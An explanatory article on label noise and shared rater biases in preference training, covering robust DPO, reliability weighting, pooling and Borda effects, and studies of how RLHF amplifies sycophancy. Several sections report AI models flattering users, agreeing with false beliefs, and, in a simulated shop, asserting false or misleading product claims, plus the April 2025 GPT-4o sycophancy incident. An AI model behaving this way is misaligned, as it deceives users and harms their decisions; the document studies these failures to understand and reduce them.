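H is the entropy of the weighted votes, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The parameter λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. Among equally reliable raters, a 4–1 vote gives an agreement of 0.28 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.03. But the weight lies between one half and 1, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

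Huang and colleagues tried this on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding it to three training methods, one of which was direct preference optimization (DPO). With comparisons from 227 raters, adding it to DPO raised the win rate of the larger model, Llama 3, from 43.7% to 46.6% on a benchmark of difficult requests, but lowered that of the smaller model, Qwen 2.5, from 78.2% to 77.1%. On a second benchmark, which adjusts for the length of answers, DPO and one of the other methods gained between 0.1 and 3 points. The third method, SimPO, gained far more, but mostly where it had performed badly on its own. On one dataset, SimPO alone cut Llama 3's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and adding the new method brought it back only to 25.6%, still below the rate before training on those data.

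Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding doubtful pairs. The share of pairs classified as ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. Dropping the pairs with the lowest self-reported rater confidence achieved about half of the DPO gain on the difficult requests, but only a fifth of the gain on the length-adjusted benchmark. Huang and colleagues found that most raters with very low reliability scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Their second dataset didn't identify its raters, so they treated everyone who appeared in the same position in the list of labels as one person. They argue that these positions still show systematic differences, but a position's score doesn't measure any individual rater's reliability.

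### Correcting the loss

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so developers can't compare raters. They can still correct for random flips if they know how common these are. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024, does this by subtracting part of the loss that a pair would have if its label were reversed:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for recorded label − e × loss for reversed label) / (1 − 2e)

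Suppose the model has learned a gap of 2 and the flip rate e is 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. The formula turns these into −0.54 and 2.79. Since 80% of the labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or 0.13, the same as with clean labels. The corrected losses vary more than the ordinary ones, so the method needs more data. It needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as training on clean labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

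Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels and scored the reviews with a program that detects sentiment. Robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99, the same as training on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. The same correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when applied to a separate reward model.

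These flips matched the method's assumptions exactly, because the rate was the same for every pair, below one half, and known in advance. Nobody knows the rate for real conversations, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values and found that 10% worked best. With Llama 2 as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, and ordinary DPO improved it by 46%.

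A single flip rate is unrealistic, because a rater is more likely to make a mistake when comparing two long legal answers than two greetings. Xu and colleagues, in a 2026 AAAI paper, keep the flip formula but give each pair its own flip rate, e. They estimate it from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the model scores the two answers. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the chatbot. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence on the chatbot's training, and above 50% the method can treat the recorded loser as the winner.

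Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset. At 40%, their method ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for Robust DPO, which was slightly worse than guessing. Robust DPO assumes a single flip rate, but the researchers had reversed every label in some groups of pairs and none in others. The test also suited their method, which used length to look for errors, because they had used features such as length to choose which labels to reverse. With no added flips, their method's accuracy was 73.1%, against 68.2% for ordinary DPO, but their win rates were practically the same, at 66.9% and 67.0%. The labels in UltraFeedback come from an AI model, so these results aren't evidence that the method can find human errors.

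The method also can't represent a bias toward one kind of answer, because its features are the same whichever answer won. For example, it can learn that raters make more mistakes when one answer is much longer than the other, but not that they favour the longer one. That bias would cause more flipped labels when the longer answer is worse and fewer when it is better.

### Error or preference?

If response A beats response B in 73% of comparisons, the true preference rate for A could be 73% with no labeling errors, 88% with 20% of the labels reversed, or 12% with 80% reversed. Robust DPO rules out the last explanation by assuming that fewer than half of the labels are reversed. If that assumption were wrong, collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

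Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem applies to all behaviour. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. This holds even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do, so further observation can't help.

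Suppose a rater always picks the warmer answer. The rater might want warm answers and be perfectly rational, want cold answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and pick warm answers by reflex. All three explanations predict the same labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation makes things worse. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that could express it. The three explanations above need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account, in which the rater wants accurate answers but is too easily impressed by a friendly tone, is longer because it has to describe the wants and the biases separately. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives another explanation of about the same length. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because the length of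 a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that nobody has settled which ones those are.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system needs some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it can't get these from behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. Developers could build these into the system. Gold labels already do this in a small way. If a developer decides that the correct answer to a sum is the right one to pick, a rater who picks the other has made an error, but nobody can write a gold label for how much warmth a panicking presenter should want.

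The assumptions will never be perfect, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for systems that learn what people want by watching them act. They first showed that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, a model of the person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour is odd at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice.

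Their second result guarantees that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. It requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including with data from real players. The guarantee doesn't apply directly to the reward models behind chatbots, because large neural networks generally don't meet its mathematical conditions. It also doesn't help much when the model of the person is very inaccurate, as when a developer treats a strong shared bias as random noise.

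Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that wrongly assuming a person is rational apart from random errors hinders a robot in learning what they want much more than the irrationality itself does. When the robot had a correct model of how a simulated person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes hindered its learning and sometimes helped. In one example of the wrong assumption, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the robot concludes that the nearby reward must be about as good. For a choice between two answers, assuming that people are rational apart from random errors gives the Bradley-Terry model.

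## Biases that raters share, and how training amplifies them

Suppose raters slightly prefer answers that open with a compliment to the user, so that when two answers are otherwise equally good, they pick the one with the compliment 55% of the time. A developer reading the labels would hardly notice this bias, and adding more raters who share it wouldn't correct it. A reward model fitted to enough of these comparisons adds about 0.2 points to an answer's score for the compliment.

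The chatbot can earn the small bonus for a compliment on every prompt. It may not be able to write a better explanation, but it can add a compliment to any answer. If one in five of the answers that raters compared had a compliment, the trained chatbot may put one in most of its answers, and three in some. The reward model still scores the answers with three compliments, even though raters never judged one and might have found it grating.

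### Confident, long and agreeable answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the style. One instruction asked for a cautious answer from someone unfamiliar with the topic, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer. Raters from Prolific then marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to provide an approximate gold label.

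| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters put the three styles in exactly the wrong order. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most, and the most in the cautious ones, which had the fewest. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

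The researchers' own figures are rough because their 300 answers covered five styles, or about 60 each, so 12.5% and 24.6% represent only about six and fourteen errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Some of the raters' shortfall may come from combining judgements by majority, as Hosking and colleagues did in their first experiment, because this discards an error that only one rater in four spots. But these problems probably don't fully explain a gap as large as 2.2% against 24.6%.

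In that first experiment, one group of raters checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error and another group scored their quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting the user's request did. Raters also let their general impression colour their judgement of the facts. They marked answers as less factual when Hosking and colleagues paired them with the wrong prompt, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A simple partial remedy is to have raters check for specific errors before they score quality. In the same data, raters who did this gave scores that tracked those errors more closely.

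Confidence and quality scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases confidence more than quality. It isn't conclusive, because the models differed in many other ways.

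Raters also prefer longer answers, up to the point where the answers start to repeat themselves. It is harder to call this a bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, but it becomes a problem when raters reward length instead of content. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study attributed the preference to a wordy and chatty style, so it is unclear how much was due to length and how much to tone.

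The bias towards agreement has received the most attention. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparisons, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic. These results don't suggest that people generally prefer flattery to the truth.

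These early findings concern models that developers have long since replaced. Current models make different mistakes, so the error rates in the table no longer describe what raters see. Researchers have since mostly studied how training on labels that contain such a preference affects models.

### When training increases agreement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat if they stop exercising, and adds that they think it can. They are wrong, but before RLHF the chatbot agrees with them in 20% of its answers and corrects them in the other 80%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training will raise the share of answers that agree with the user.

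They assume that training reaches the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is a known result that each answer's probability then changes like this:

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the chatbot's old answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of this quantity.) The change in how often the chatbot agrees follows from this:

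change = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, and M_agree and M_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. Everything else in the formula is positive, so agreement increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.2 and the correction scores 0. With the penalty β at 0.1, M_agree is exp(2), or 7.4, and M_correct is 1. Z is 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 1, or about 2.3, so the probability of agreeing rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.4 / 2.3, or 0.45. After training, the chatbot agrees with the false belief 65% of the time. If the developer halves β, it agrees 93% of the time.

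The formula amplifies a preference for corrections in the same way as a preference for flattery. If 55% of raters had chosen the correction, the same training would have cut agreement from 20% to about 3%. The starting rate matters too. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when a model is confident of the facts, whatever the user thinks. In the example, a chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time at first would end up at 7%, which is well below 65% but still a sevenfold increase.

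Real answers vary in quality, which complicates the condition. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of the comparisons, but their average score is slightly below that of the corrections, because the fawning answer's score is so low. Under very gentle training, the direction of change depends on the average scores, so agreement would fall a little. At a β of 0.1, it would rise to 93%, because the chatbot can drop the fawning answers and keep the other agreeing ones. The opposite can also happen if a few excellent corrections score far above everything else.

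Shapira and colleagues show that, for gentle training, the raters' bias can be summarised by one number, the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this number is above zero. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, do not affect it.

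When raters prefer answers that support the user's views, a developer can't remove this bias by balancing the topics. The raters will favour a left-wing answer for a left-wing user and a right-wing answer for a right-wing one. The dataset as a whole may look even-handed, but the reward model will still learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

### Taking the bonus away

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief:

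penalty = β × log(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if that is negative

In the simple example, the penalty is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 points, which cancels the raters' bonus and brings agreement back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the trained models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of everything else the raters taught it. The penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, so the original 20% remains.

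The proof assumes that the developer knows when a user's belief is false and can reliably detect agreement with it. Both are easy in the muscle and fat example. But users often imply a view in how they frame a question, and a detector may be unable to tell a neutral answer from a mildly approving one. Training against a faulty detector also teaches the chatbot to agree in ways the detector misses. And a developer who knew which beliefs were false could often reward the correct answer directly, as with other gold labels.

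Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their correction on a trained model. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. No one yet knows whether their exact correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty.

### How often reward models prefer agreement

To test the first half of the theory, they had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. For about 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The rate was similar for all three, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

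This also means that the reward models scored the correction higher for most prompts. Even the 30 to 40% may be too high, because the model was told to support the user's view in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other. The reward models may have rewarded the more encouraging tone of the first set, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. At least one of the prompts also contains no false belief, since the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and guesses blue. The reward models have at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

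The prediction about the direction of change held up better. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, then had a different chatbot write several answers to each and used the reward model to pick the best. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on prompts where correction did. Small gaps in score can have a large effect on this kind of selection because only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, a chatbot that agrees 20% of the time would agree 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% with sixteen.

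In a comparison of a version of Llama 3 before and after reinforcement learning, the later version was more sycophantic. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows the effect in actual training and not just in selection.

### When users rate their own conversations

Hired raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, while a ChatGPT user rating a response is judging an answer to their own question and may be finding out that they were wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings produces more sycophancy than training on hired raters' ratings.

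They reason that people can favour an agreeing answer because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same belief themselves. When a user has a misconception, only some hired raters share it. Suppose people who believe muscle turns into fat choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If one in ten hired raters has the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 44% of their comparisons and scores 0.24 points below the correction. If the users who asked the question, all of whom have the misconception, rate the answers instead, it wins 80% and scores 1.39 points above. Training on the hired raters' choices would push the chatbot towards correcting the user, while training on the users' choices would push it towards agreeing.

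Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly, though it wouldn't be hard to do so by showing the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who didn't. Users know better than hired raters what they wanted, but that helps them judge whether an answer is useful, not whether it is true.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers train models for immediate user satisfaction. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers used versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) that an earlier project had trained with RLHF, partly on conversations in a simulated shop.

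Liang and colleagues tested Llama 3 as a shop assistant before and after RLHF. The assistant had information about the products, while the customer saw only their prices and asked for a feature, such as an 8K screen. The researchers varied the assistant's information about the cheapest product. When it had no information about the feature, Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% of the time afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

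The researchers also asked the trained model multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities it assigned to the options as a measure of its internal beliefs. Its claims no longer matched these probabilities, and it often asserted things to which it assigned a low probability. Training had therefore not simply made it worse at reading the product table.

Satisfaction rose at the same time, with over 80% of answers receiving the top rating of 5 after RLHF, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. Paltering, which means making statements that are true but misleading, became 57.8% more common in the shop, and unverified claims became 55.6% more common. For example, an assistant palters when it praises a fund's past returns but leaves out its high risk. The loss to customers associated with paltering also nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 points on the study's measure of how well their purchases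 served them.

On the other two sets of prompts, one about AI assistants in various jobs and one about politics, all four kinds of misleading language increased much less, by about 4 to 10%. The large increases therefore came from a setting where a false claim pleases the customer and the customer can't check it before giving a rating.

An AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. In two studies by Liang and colleagues, with 1,200 and 300 human participants, its labels matched the majority's 70 to 90% of the time. But the participants hardly agreed with one another, so the majority is a weak standard. The main text attributes the satisfaction ratings to "evaluators" without making clear whether these were people or models. The experiment is good evidence about what training for satisfaction does to a model, but it can't show how real customers would have rated the same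 answers.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, then described how this happened in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

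The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, "likely" amplified the shift. In some cases the memory feature, which carries over information from earlier conversations, made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post reports a test that removed only the ratings. The case fits the conjecture about users' ratings, but other parts of the update may also have contributed.

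Automated tests of the model's behaviour before release generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model also liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

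The user trial was unlikely to reveal this fault, because people who reward agreement in training will probably reward it in a trial too. The testers could notice it because they were judging the model's general behaviour and weren't being flattered about their own plans.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

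Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions, try out some models on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI had already said it would revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it may do less about flattery they continue to enjoy, such as being told for months that their business plan is brilliant.

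### Was the sycophancy there before?

The formula above suggests that human feedback amplifies sycophancy already present in the model, which is a weaker claim than the common one that feedback causes it. Training multiplies the probability of answers that the model could already produce. If the starting model never agreed with a false belief, the probability p of doing so would be zero, and training would not change it. The theory therefore predicts some sycophancy before RLHF, and the dispute is about how much each stage of training adds.

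The most direct evidence on where sycophancy comes from is by Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from models trained only on text to finished products. They note that researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy, although early measurements had found it in models without such training. Their results point to two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

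Some models give up a correct answer when the user objects. This behavior was largely absent from the models trained only on text but present in every later version. When the user's objection named another answer, most of these later models dropped answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. The user's tone of disagreement seems to have mattered more than the model's confidence.

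This is weaker support for the common account than it first appears, because the later versions that Yao and colleagues tested include models fine-tuned only on example answers. If those models already give way to objections, comparisons can't be the origin of the habit. It may come from example conversations in which an assistant apologises and corrects itself. A model trained only on text may also keep to its answer partly because it hasn't yet learned to take part in a conversation, in which case its firmness is weak evidence that it favours the truth.

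Human feedback can still make a chatbot more likely to back down when a user says it is wrong, as the comparison of Llama 3 before and after reinforcement learning suggests. But a developer who removed all bias from the raters' comparisons might still have a chatbot that does this. To fix it, the developer would also have to change the example answers or reward the model for standing by a correct answer under pressure.

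## Why raters disagree, and what pooling their judgements does

Many raters prefer agreeable answers, which shifts their labels in the same direction. On other questions raters disagree, but the standard method still has to give each answer a single score. It does this by pooling the labels, which means treating them as if they all came from one person.

### How often raters agree

Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from early RLHF papers. Two raters, or a rater and a researcher, agreed 63% to 77% of the time.

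*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports newer figures for agreement between raters in two datasets. It uses Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where three to five did. For a choice between two equally popular options, 73% agreement would be a kappa of 0.46. The comparison is rough, because the newer figures also take ties and the strength of preferences into account, but there is no sign that agreement has improved.

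Raters can disagree often even when they all want the same thing, because they make mistakes. Suppose all raters had the same preference on every pair but each picked the wrong answer at random 16% of the time. Two of them would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), which is about the InstructGPT figure. Random errors in 13% to 24% of judgements would account for the whole range of agreement rates in the early papers.

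Disagreement is harder to explain as careless mistakes when raters on both sides have strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters on each side had a significant preference in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who trained on it would not have seen most of this conflict.

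### What they disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out the smallest categories.

| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | A user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
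| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | A simpler or harder explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to explain ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
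| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A false claim about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, since factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced over 75% of them. The method doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and their list has no category for a rater who wasn't paying attention. If a bored rater picks the short necklace answer at random, the pair will probably end up under "length". The "errors" row covers the chatbot's mistakes, which raters may overlook or weigh differently. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa of about 0.6).

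Raters sometimes disagree because a request is unclear. A user who asks a model to act as a database server might want a first-person description or a command prompt to type into, and a rater who assumes one will mark down the other. A question can also be ambiguous only to some people. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963.

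Raters can also understand the request but read the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean doing what the user asked, and another may take it to mean doing what is good for the user. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied an extreme case. In half of Anthropic's public dataset, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

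The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model predicted which answer raters found more helpful no better than chance. The combined model was right 68.2% of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6%. Pooling the two standards therefore produced a compromise that neither group of raters had been asked for. The developers knew which standard each rater in this dataset had used, but when raters interpret the same instruction in two ways, the data doesn't show which interpretation each rater used.

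Differences in values are harder to count. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants rated the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100 before talking to any chatbot. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with little spread. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. People therefore disagree about whether a chatbot should take their differences in values into account. Most participants agreed that helpfulness is important, but they could still disagree about which answers are helpful.

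Some disagreement disappears when raters don't have to pick a winner. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians mark chatbot answers as acceptable or not, on topics such as religion and language policy. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

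Chua and colleagues attribute this to people's different cultural and historical perspectives, all of them valid, but the 79% figure can't show that. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The study does show that people often accept an answer they would have to reject in a forced choice. A reward model would give the runner-up a somewhat lower score rather than discard it entirely, as the researchers' analysis assumes.

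### Who the raters are

If people differ in their values, it matters whom developers hire as raters, but little is public about who these raters are. According to Casper and colleagues, about half of InstructGPT's raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Of the raters Anthropic used for an early model, 68% were white.

PRISM tried to recruit a more representative group of raters. Its participants were born in 75 countries and included UK and US samples meant to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Even so, the group was disproportionately white, Western and educated. All spoke English and worked on Prolific, and 84% had already used a language model in some form. Background somewhat influenced what people chose to talk about, but every common topic attracted people of many backgrounds.

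Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used fewer people but collected far more labels per item. They had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics. Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups; here the researchers recruited for balance across age and ethnicity.

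Raters of the same ethnicity didn't necessarily agree with one another, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability score, while white raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, by the share who chose the most popular response. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so these differences could easily reflect who happened to sign up.

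Aroyo and colleagues also had to decide which disagreement to keep. They removed 19 of the 123 raters (15%) for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These are sensible quality checks, but the check for identical labels could also remove a rater who sincerely believes that a chatbot's words can't hurt anybody.

Pooling judgements can hide disagreement between groups even when the raters are diverse. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split 49% to 48% on whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples). Among young Malays, 73% wanted to keep them, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Pooling a representative sample would give the reward model a near tie, which doesn't reflect the views of either group.

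In practice, a reward model may not learn to treat a split between raters as a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between the two answers' predicted scores was 1.57 when raters agreed on the winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34, closer to agreement on a winner than to a tie. Training on every rater's label separately didn't solve this. In theory, an even split should then produce a gap of zero, but the model has to predict from the text alone whether raters will split.

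### A vote hides how much people care

Since a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater feels, even a reward model that predicted every vote correctly could give a higher score to the answer that benefits people less on average. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But the average benefit is 4 units for B (0.4 × 10) and 0.6 for A (0.6 × 1).

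Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. If the company trains the chatbot on users' choices, it will mention the grants less. This saves most users a few seconds, but students who need the grants may miss their chance to go to college.

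More comparisons wouldn't help. If the 40% gained only 1 from B instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A would then be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

Pooling ranks answers correctly by average benefit if each person's deviation from that average is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer (the proof also needs a mild condition on the distribution's shape). This assumption about deviations is plausible for two recipes whose appeal varies more or less at random from person to person, but it fails for the grants, which matter a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

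Mistakes can also help pooled comparisons reflect how much people care. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from A, 40% gain 10 from B, and each person follows their own Bradley-Terry formula. The first group then chooses A only 73% of the time, while the second almost always chooses B. B wins 56% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4), up from 40% if nobody made mistakes, because people who care less choose less consistently. How much the pooled comparisons reflect strength of preference therefore depends on how decisive people are.

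### How a third answer can change the winner

When there are more than two possible answers, pooling raters' judgements follows the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to an alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for Bradley-Terry reward models, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

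Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted total of wins against all its opponents matches its actual total, so an answer with more total wins gets a higher score.

Suppose raters rank three answers to the person panicking about a presentation: a warm one (A), a practical one (B) and a blunt one (C). The order is A, B, C for 60% of raters and B, C, A for the other 40%.

| Answer | Chance of beating the others | Total |
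|---|---|---|
| A, warm | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C | 1.2 |
| B, practical | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C | 1.4 |
| C, blunt | 0.4 against A, 0 against B | 0.4 |

Dividing each total by 2 gives the average and leaves the order unchanged. B comes first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If C's score is set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the reward model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time.

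Without the blunt answer, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A wins. No rater has changed their mind, but removing an answer that nobody wanted the chatbot to give will make it warmer instead of more practical. A developer can cause this without noticing, since the answers that raters compare usually come from whichever models are available at the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that adding several similar options can also change a Borda winner.

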